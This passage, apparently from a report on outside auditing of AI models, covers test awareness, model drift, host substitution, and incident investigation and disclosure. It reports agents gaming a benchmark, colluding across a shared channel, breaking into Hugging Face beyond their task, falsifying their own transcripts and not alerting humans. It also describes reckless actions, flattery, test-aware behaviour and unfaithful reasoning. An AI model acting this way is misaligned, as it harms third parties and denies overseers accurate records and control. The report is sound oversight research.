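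An evaluator could try to tell the explanations apart by suppressing the same features while the model answers real requests for misuse. If the model also cooperated more with those requests, the second explanation would become more likely. The steering also reduced how much Opus 4.6 wrote about tests more than it reduced the model's unspoken awareness of them.

Later assessments use internal evidence in other ways. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card reports that Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, was aware at the time that it was doing something it should not. If that is correct, better instructions about what is forbidden may not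 be enough to prevent such actions. But this conclusion depends on Anthropic's interpretation of the internal activity, which outsiders cannot check without similar access.

Anthropic did all of these analyses on its own models. Goodfire's planned work at OpenAI would give an outside organisation a comparable role. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critical review on the forum LessWrong, adds that the evaluators in the Opus 4.8 assessment were mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Apollo Research argues that test awareness makes white-box access necessary for outside evaluators. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its difficulty with Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the problem.

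### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that internal explanations are incomplete. A model may be deceptive even if an evaluator searches its features and finds none for deception, because the autoencoder may have missed the concept or someone may have mislabelled the feature.

An incomplete explanation can still provide a useful lead. In one set of runs, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator had to discover a model's bias against AI regulation. It succeeded once in 16 attempts with ordinary chat and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy until the bias showed. The model's answers confirmed the lead, so the investigator did not have to trust the feature labels. But two of the prompting tools did better on this model, with 15 successes each.

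A harder problem is that nobody knows the right answer for a real model. Auditing games provide one, but only for faults that researchers have deliberately trained in, and such training can leave unusually clear traces. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model only on narrow data about the secret. This made internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word, so they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation.

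Researchers can partly answer this objection by testing each method on models trained in different ways. Across all the tools in AuditBench, the investigator found the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group is most like future models, so a tool's success on one group gives little reason to trust it on a new model.

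Prompting often works better than interpretability tools and takes fewer resources, which is the strongest objection to using them. But prompting works only if the evaluator can get the model to reveal something. Cedar's answers gave the blue team no useful clues, while the probes pointed in the right direction. In the hardest group in AuditBench, no prompting or interpretability tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, so prompting has no clear advantage against models that are good at concealment.

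Internal methods can also test explanations that prompts cannot. When Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning, they could change only the thoughts about testing that the model had written down. Steering can in principle also change thoughts the model has not written down, although the results for Opus 4.6 suggest that it does not yet do so reliably. An outside evaluator with only a few days would probably learn more from well-designed prompts and, where the developer allows it, a little further training of the model. Internal methods are most worth the extra access when a specific question remains after examining the outputs, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

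## What has to be checked again after release?

A test before release covers one version of a model under one set of conditions. After release, the developer updates the model, other companies host altered copies, and product makers retrain it and connect it to tools. Even if nothing changes, the public will use the model in ways that no tester tried. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

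### How a result goes out of date

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether an audit still held a year later. In September 2025, models from four developers received a start-up pitch and generated an amount to invest. Only the founder's name and university varied, so a consistent difference in the amounts was evidence of bias. A year later, Facchini could repeat the audit in the same way for only one of the four models. Developers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the original route.

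The remaining model, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was tested under the same name with exactly the same prompts in both years. It favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 and by 0.37 in 2026. Its preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later found no detectable change, so ordinary variation between runs probably does not explain the differences. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or replaced it, but Facchini could not tell which, and the 2025 records do not confirm which model answered.

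Part of the original finding still held. Every model favoured elite universities in every run, including the models that replaced retired ones. An audit of several models may therefore identify a bias that persists from one model to the next, but someone has to measure its size again. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but the developers in Facchini's study give between zero and six months' notice when they change or retire a model.

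### Failures too rare for a test

A result can also mislead when the model stays the same. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs, or 0.1% in this case. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 10,000. Lowering the limit to ten failures a day would take about three million clean runs.

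This calculation assumes that the test runs resemble a random sample of real use. If the evaluator used 100 prompts and ran each one 30 times, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, there are only 100 independent tests. The limit is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

Repeating a test does not reveal failures in uses that the test leaves out. Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day, 1% of them are in a language that no test prompt used, and the model fails in 5% of those. It would fail in 5,000 conversations a day, and the evaluator would find none of these failures by rerunning the original test.

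Reading a random sample of real conversations avoids the problem of unrepresentative prompts, but it is a slow way to find rare failures. A reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations a day has a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure within three days. For a one-in-a-million failure, the reviewer would need about eight years to have the same chance, even though the failure would happen ten times a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. To find such failures sooner, reviewers have to target their search, for example with automated filters or reports from the people affected.

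### Detecting an unannounced change

Outside testers who can only send prompts can still check whether a live service behaves like the model that evaluators tested. They collect many answers to each prompt from both the service and a trusted reference, then use a two-sample test to estimate whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The reference can be a copy of published weights that the testers run themselves, or answers saved earlier from the service.

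Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same character. They then calculate

distance = S(reference, reference) + S(live, live) − 2 × S(reference, live)

where each S is the average similarity between answers to the same prompt. If two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Identical services would give a distance of about zero. To find out whether chance could produce a 6, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least as large.

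In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine hosts, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Hosts have a financial reason to alter a model, because storing its weights less precisely (quantization) makes it cheaper to run. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, but according to the paper's disclosure, the company did not see the results before publication.

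In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) audited 96 services on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts. He sent each service 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a bird", for $7.20 in total. Twenty-two services, or 23%, answered differently from other hosts of the same model. This figure can't be compared directly with the 35% from 2024, because Parikh compared the hosts with each other rather than with the developers' own weights. One bad host can also make the honest hosts of the same model look different.

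Most of the differences were too small to suggest a swapped model, since 92 of the 96 services still resembled the model they claimed to run more than any other. The clearest exception sold Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. It gave Gemma's answers, usually called itself Gemma when asked, and charged for exactly the number of tokens that Gemma would use. The host replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts.

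The problem looks worse among unofficial resellers, which offer access to models in countries where the developer does not sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 services from three such resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Three resellers cannot represent the whole market, but the researchers found 187 academic papers that had used such services. Some published results may therefore come from a different model than the one named in the paper.

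### What a detected change means

A two-sample test can show that answers differ, but not why. Parikh found that some hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash had the model reason before nearly every answer, while others never did. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) lists updated weights, permitted quantization and stored answers as other innocent explanations. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs 250 requests and costs less than five cents, but an honest service can fail it just because a setting changed.

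Standing instructions that a host adds to every request have the same effect. Parikh reports that another team found Gao and colleagues' test rejected models 67% of the time when the host had added such instructions but had not swapped the weights. These rejections are false alarms if the aim is to detect swapped weights. For a firm that relies on the model's behaviour, they may reflect a real change, and the sensible response is to rerun the safety tests on the live service.

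A dishonest host could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by changing their prompts and mixing them with ordinary requests.

Evaluations need to be repeated after release because a service can change the day after it is checked. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. Almost all affected models with published weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers counted only shifts far outside a service's usual fluctuations, so they probably missed small ones. They also had no independent record of what had changed. Two hosts declined to give details, though one said it makes changes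 regularly.

This monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for hourly checks using Gao and colleagues' method. But it needs word probabilities, which only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this need by finding prompts where two possible first words are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can change which word it produces. They cite a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A developer's promise to announce its updates would not cover accidental changes like this.

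### What product makers change

A firm that trains a model further on its own examples can unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. *SafeTune* (2026) traces this finding to an experiment in which ordinary, harmless training examples made a leading model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of models with published weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which just 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards. Screening the training data for harmful content does not prevent this, because these examples contain none.

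Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and how much depends on the amount and type of training. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on harmful examples. Within 20 passes through the data, the success rate of attacks on the model rose from almost nothing to nearly 100%. Training on mathematics or code had a similar but milder effect. The models kept getting better at the task they were learning, so a firm that measured only task performance would have missed the weakening safeguards. Training methods designed to preserve safety delayed the decline but did not stop it.

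*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about how further training affects safety can also change with the benchmark or the judge that marks the answers. A product maker should therefore run several safety tests before and after the training, with the same settings and the same judge.

Outsiders can examine only the modified models that firms publish, and these are not a random sample. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, selected public versions of two small models and favoured those with good documentation. Versions that firms use privately could be better or worse.

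Adding a tool can make the same mistake more serious. If a model follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, a product that only writes summaries may produce a bad one, while a product with access to the user's email could send private messages to a stranger. A test of the model alone would have missed the weaknesses that the US government's testers found in ChatGPT Agent. The developer also cannot test every combination of tools in advance, since a product maker choosing among ten optional tools has 1,024 possible set-ups.

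### Who can test what

No single company sees the whole chain from model to product. Raman and colleagues want companies that provide models to study how development decisions affect a model's fairness, and to disclose whom they supply, or at least enough for outside researchers to do such studies. They want companies that build products with those models to disclose information about their users and how they personalise the system, and to test it in the setting where it is used.

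| Who | What they can test | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The base model after each update, and patterns across its own traffic | Product makers' accounts of how they use the model and where it fails |
| Host | Whether its service matches the original weights | Reference answers and recommended settings from the developer |
| Product maker | The complete product, with its instructions, data, tools and users | The exact model version, notice of changes, and time to compare old and new versions |
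| External evaluator | The live service and the public product, or more with permission | Version records, the original test conditions, and access to private set-ups |

Facchini proposes that every answer from a model should carry a record of the version that produced it, and that a change of model should trigger a new audit. This would help when providers report updates honestly, but the host that sold Gemma as Llama could have attached a false record, so outside spot checks would still be necessary. Brundage and colleagues would use automated monitoring for fast-changing services, new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and periodic reviews for matters that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

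### Evidence that keeps arriving

Users run far more "tests" than any evaluator, but their reports are a poor measure of how often a model fails:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported

If a model is used 10 million times a day and fails 0.1% of the time, it fails 10,000 times a day. If users notice half of those failures and report 2% of the ones they notice, the developer receives 100 reports a day. A rise to 200 could mean that the model has become worse, that more people are using it, or that the company has added a report button. People are also more likely to report a crash than a plausible wrong answer, which they may never notice.

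Incident databases collect cases of harm from many companies, which helps people spot failures that recur across products. The public AI Incident Database draws heavily on news reports, so it over-represents dramatic cases and well-known companies. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, because nobody knows how many uses went well. A rise in entries may also reflect more press attention.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for the flaws they find. They attract skilled people to look for problems the developer's staff may have missed, and a reproducible attack is strong evidence that a flaw exists. But participants concentrate on the kinds of flaw that earn rewards. If a bounty produces no reports, the model may be robust, or the reward may be too small. The number of successful attacks is also weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter a problem.

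Public transcripts let outsiders study real conversations without the developer's permission. One large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, covers many different models. But people who try models on a public website are unlikely to represent a bank's customers or a hospital's staff, and they may avoid sensitive subjects if they know others will read the conversation. The transcripts also cover only the models that were available when they were collected.

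Running the same benchmark repeatedly makes results easier to compare over time, but the questions can leak into training data, and the average score can stay stable while the model develops a new failure that the questions don't cover. Small declines are also hard to detect. If a model answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is four percentage points, so a single run could easily miss a fall of three points. Using more questions would reduce the error but cost more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe DailyBench, a volunteer-scale project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

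## How do outsiders find the cause of a failure?

Checks after release can reveal that a model has failed, but the right repair depends on why it failed. If a shop's AI assistant promises refunds that the shop does not offer, the model may have learned in training to please customers, the shop's database may contain an old policy, or an engineer may have left out an instruction. Retraining the model would not correct the old policy.

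### The steps of a failure analysis

1. Preserve the records: the transcripts, the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and the logs of its tools. This has to happen before anyone makes repairs, which can overwrite the evidence.
2. Rebuild the timeline. Visible damage usually comes late, so investigators look for the earliest point at which the model departed from what its developer expected.
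3. Sort the transcripts into kinds of failure. It helps to start with a random sample, because the transcripts that people pass around tend to be the most dramatic ones.
4. Form rival explanations and work out where their predictions differ.
5. Rerun the model many times with one factor changed and compare the failure rates. AISI did this when it rewrote the instructions in its supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra. If the failure is rare, investigators can restart the model from a point in the transcript shortly before it went wrong.
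6. Trace the cause back to the training, the data, the instructions, the surrounding software or the people overseeing the model.

Sometimes one of these explains most of what happened. Anthropic found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the real internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

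Other failures need several causes at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents cheat in 1% of ordinary runs, in 2% if their task is impossible, in 2% if they can message each other, and in 40% if both are true. Removing either factor cuts the rate from 40% to 2%, so an investigator who tested only one of them would give it nearly all the blame. Running all four combinations shows how much of the rate depends on having both factors together:

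40% − 2% − 2% + 1% = 37 percentage points

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

The quickest way to investigate a failure is to ask the model why it did something. But the model has no log of its internal computations, so it generates a likely explanation from the conversation so far, much as it would for someone else's behaviour.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, since it may have influenced the action, but it can omit important causes. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning likewise contained few signs of its underperformance on safety research.

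Investigators can still use a model's explanation as a lead and test it with a rerun. If the explanation is that the instructions were unclear, investigators can clarify them and see whether the failure stops.

### The Hugging Face investigation

One of OpenAI's internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done to the networks. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

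Two METR researchers and one from Redwood published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from messages between agents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

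The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

METR traces this to a flaw in the benchmark. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed the other agents while looking.

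Within hours, the agents had found how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They did not rely on these answers, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check of their transcripts that would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up, when they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

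About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

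### What the agents were after

METR concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Before its report, the usual explanation was that they were trying to steal answers. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring software and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When asked to pick one main motive per agent, it chose the scoring software for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30.

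These figures support METR's explanation, but stealing answers remains a plausible motive for a large minority. The two motives are hard to separate, since an agent could study another agent's records to learn about the scoring. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the labels depend on what the agents wrote about their own reasons.

A wish to help other agents also seems to have mattered. Some agents risked ruining their own attempt at the task to run experiments whose results would be useful to the group. That risk makes their actions better evidence than a statement of motive. Sol labelled only 21 of the 100 agents as motivated by helping others, but it was looking for the agents' reasons for joining the attack, and an agent that took cooperation for granted might not have mentioned it.

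### How far the cause was traced

METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI researchers could not use it either. Reruns of GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered only about 5% of the agents involved. The investigation therefore identified several likely causes but could not measure how much each contributed.

| Possible cause | Evidence from the investigation | Test that could help settle it |
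|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The agents that began looking for cheats usually had one | Give the same agents only solvable tasks |
| Belief in a second check | Agents discussed the check at length and worked to defeat it | Tell the agents how the scoring really works |
| Contact with other agents | Over 90% of those already on the message board joined the attack | Run the same tasks with no shared channel |
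| Training to cooperate | An OpenAI researcher said agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases | Compare checkpoints from before and after that training |

Investigators can't rerun the human part of a failure, so they need staff interviews and internal records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the breach when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

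OpenAI's account goes further back than METR's. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security. The remedies in OpenAI's technical report include changes to training, network security, monitoring and incident response.

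METR's researchers did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how training produced the behaviour and whether the remedies will work.

### The limits of six days

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the incident: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The agreement excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, which is important to know for preventing another.

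OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the removed material was not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers first had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 285. To see how much they were missing, they took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They succeeded for only three of 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

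OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a much larger set. It was chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the message board. This time the researchers could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. Wilson's formula gives a range of about 95% to nearly 100% for the true share of messages that could be linked, so the final set was close to complete.

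The extra days also changed the findings, because the researchers learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. All the cases they found were obvious small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

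Some evidence was gone before the researchers arrived. On July 6, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI had replaced the shared system, erasing the messages agents had left there before the main incident.

### Searching transcripts in bulk

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Investigators increasingly have a language model do most of the reading. They describe a behaviour in plain words, the model marks passages that seem to match, and people check a selection. The nonprofit Transluce makes a tool for this called Docent. Transluce will review a large number of OpenAI's transcripts in a six-week project starting in December 2026, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

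METR's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to run 12 such searches over the whole set. Sol explained the context of each passage it marked and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. The AI agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis during the investigation, which used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

The researchers' checks give some idea of how reliable these methods were:

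| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find agents that considered alerting a human | 10 hits, of which 3 to 6 were real |
| Find falsified transcript entries | An early, broader search for deception missed them; a later one found 96 transcripts but missed some known cases |
| Count agents interested in altering their transcripts | About 20% under a narrow definition, about 50% under a looser one |
| Estimate when each action happened | Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off |

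These checks suggest that AI readers are useful for finding examples but much less reliable for counting them. However, the checks come from one investigation and are not a proper benchmark, so another model or a better prompt could give different results.

Two measures describe the accuracy of a search:

precision = real cases found ÷ all passages flagged

recall = real cases found ÷ all real cases in the records

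Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because people can read the flagged passages. For the search about alerting humans, it was between 30% and 60%. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many cases the search missed. If two searches work independently, investigators can estimate the total from their overlap:

total cases ≈ (cases found by search 1 × cases found by search 2) ÷ cases found by both

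If one search finds 80 cases, another finds 60, and 48 appear in both, the total is about 100. But two searches with the same language model probably miss the same difficult cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

False alarms and missed incidents are both bigger problems when failures are rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find its four incidents. A search that wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million would produce about 481 false alarms, so even if it caught all four incidents, fewer than 1% of the transcripts it flagged would be real incidents. Anthropic also missed one incident at first. It disclosed three in July but didn't discover the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

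The AI reader can also be biased. METR's researchers found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Sol was one of the models under investigation, and the researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk. Investigators could also plant known cases among the transcripts and count how many the reader finds.

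### A failure that OpenAI analysed itself

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an early assessment of the cause. It had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. A simplified version of the training reward shows how this could happen:

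reward = main score + w × score from user ratings

Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main score and two points higher on user ratings. The flattering answer then earns the larger reward whenever w, the weight on user ratings, is above 0.5. A developer could raise w above 0.5 to make answers more popular without noticing that the reward now favors flattery over honesty.

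OpenAI also said it had released the update because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and went ahead.

Outsiders who had saved answers from before, during and after the update could compare them to confirm the symptoms and check that withdrawing the update had helped. But outsiders could not check the cause, because that would have required the training rewards and data, and ideally a second version of the model trained without the user ratings. They also had no access to the trial results or the testers' comments, and once OpenAI had withdrawn the update, they could no longer query the faulty model.

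OpenAI's account is plausible, and it is somewhat more credible because the company admitted mistakes that made it look bad. But it covers how training produced the behaviour and why the company's safeguards failed, the same subjects that METR's agreement excluded a year later. Outsiders could not test the developer's explanation of these subjects in either case.

### Proposals for standing investigation bodies

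When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The NTSB is a government agency that recommends changes but does not regulate airlines. It can demand evidence, and the airline does not choose the investigators or their questions. Manufacturers help establish the facts but take no part in the board's analysis.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board in 2017. After the Hugging Face incident, critics of OpenAI's terms called for the kind of access the NTSB has, and for laws that require an investigation once an incident reaches a certain severity. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's current law did not require OpenAI to report that incident.

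A standing body could set its own questions and order a company to keep the faulty model available for reruns. It could also compare incidents across companies. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests within a few months of each other, and a body with access to both companies' records could look for a shared cause.

One objection to compulsory investigations is that companies may record and disclose less if they fear them. METR's researchers write that a similar worry, that their own report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. In aviation, US law reduces this problem by barring lawyers from using the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would encourage openness but could make it harder for victims to prove their case.

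Speed is another difficulty. An NTSB investigation usually takes one to two years, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. The board partly makes up for the delay by publishing early facts within about a month and issuing urgent recommendations. METR's team took four weeks from agreement to publication, but it answered only narrow questions and relied heavily on OpenAI's staff and computers. A public body would need its own experts, who are scarce, and enough computing power to rerun the models.

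Deciding what to investigate would also be hard. A plane crash is obvious, but AI models make mistakes all the time, and most of those mistakes do little harm. If the duty to investigate began only when a developer recognised a serious incident, it could begin late. OpenAI, for example, did not at first know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Aviation investigators also have flight recorders, which the law requires and which are built to survive a crash. AI developers decide what to log. OpenAI's transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, many were missing small pieces, and agents had falsified entries in some. An investigation body would have little evidence to work with unless the law also required records that the models could not alter.

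## How are findings reported, and to whom?

An outsider who finds a flaw in a model has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to say. If the flaw is in a shared base model, or in several developers' models, dozens of companies may need to know, and the finder usually cannot determine which ones.

### How software security handles it

Software researchers settled on a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and keeps it secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the maker confirms and fixes it. The finder then publishes the details, and users can check whether they have installed the fix. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordination centre such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the companies.

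The order in which people learn of a flaw depends on what they can do with the information. The developer hears first because it can fix the flaw. Other developers with the same flaw should hear before anyone publishes a fix, since attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Firms that build on the software need time to install the fix or switch off a feature. A government agency may need to know early if hospitals or power networks are at risk. The public hears last because a full description also helps attackers, but a fixed publication date puts pressure on the developer to finish. If attackers are already using the flaw, users should be warned immediately because waiting leaves them exposed.

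*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that outside disclosure greatly speeds up software repairs. There is no comparable evidence yet for AI models.

### Why models are harder

A flaw in a model often shows up in only some of its responses to a prompt, whereas a software vulnerability is usually either present or not. If a model answers a prompt wrongly 5% of the time and the developer tries it ten times, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the developer sees no wrong answers, and it may then dismiss the report. Whoever reports the flaw therefore has to give the failure rate and the number of attempts.

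The finder also has to show that the behaviour is a flaw, since no specification covers every answer a model might give. In a trial at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, organisers gave participants a document stating the model's purpose. Participants had to submit statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes.

Many flaws also affect more than one model. A prompt that gets past one developer's safeguards may work on another's, but *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Even when researchers contact every company themselves, the flaw may not get fixed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a team that told several suppliers of language models about an attack using invisible changes to a text. The team got little response, and most suppliers did not fix the problem at the time.

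Flaws in a model often cannot be fully fixed. A developer can train a model to resist one attack technique while similar ones still work, and it cannot recall copies of published weights. The 90-day disclosure period may therefore end with the flaw still unfixed. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of flaw, how often it occurs and which models it affects, but withhold the prompts that trigger it.

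### Where reports go now

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among those that did mention them, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model through its answers) and 71% accepted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Only 45% accepted reports of harmful output, 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% accepted invented facts.

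In a comparison of 320 public incidents with companies' policies on accepting reports, most of the incidents involved harmful or false content, which companies are least willing to accept reports about. The incident records depend partly on press coverage, so the mismatch between the problems that occur and the reports companies accept may be smaller than it looks.

The *FLARE-AI* survey of 12 reporting systems found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities. Researchers who wanted to warn everyone affected often had to enter much the same information in several forms.

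### A standard report and a shared route

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect researchers legally. A shared system would distribute each report to everyone it may concern.

Software security already has rules of engagement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual ones: researchers test only the systems the company has opened to testing, avoid disrupting the service, and report what they find promptly. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

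*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a shared reporting system in which organizations could subscribe to tags. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to those tagged "cybersecurity". People who find problems would then not have to work out who is affected.

*FLARE-AI* turns these ideas into an open-source form, developed with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Whoever files a report can download it or send it to recipients they choose. By default the system keeps no copy, because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

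The report below is invented, and its flaw is harmless to describe. Most of its fields come from the *FLARE-AI* form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
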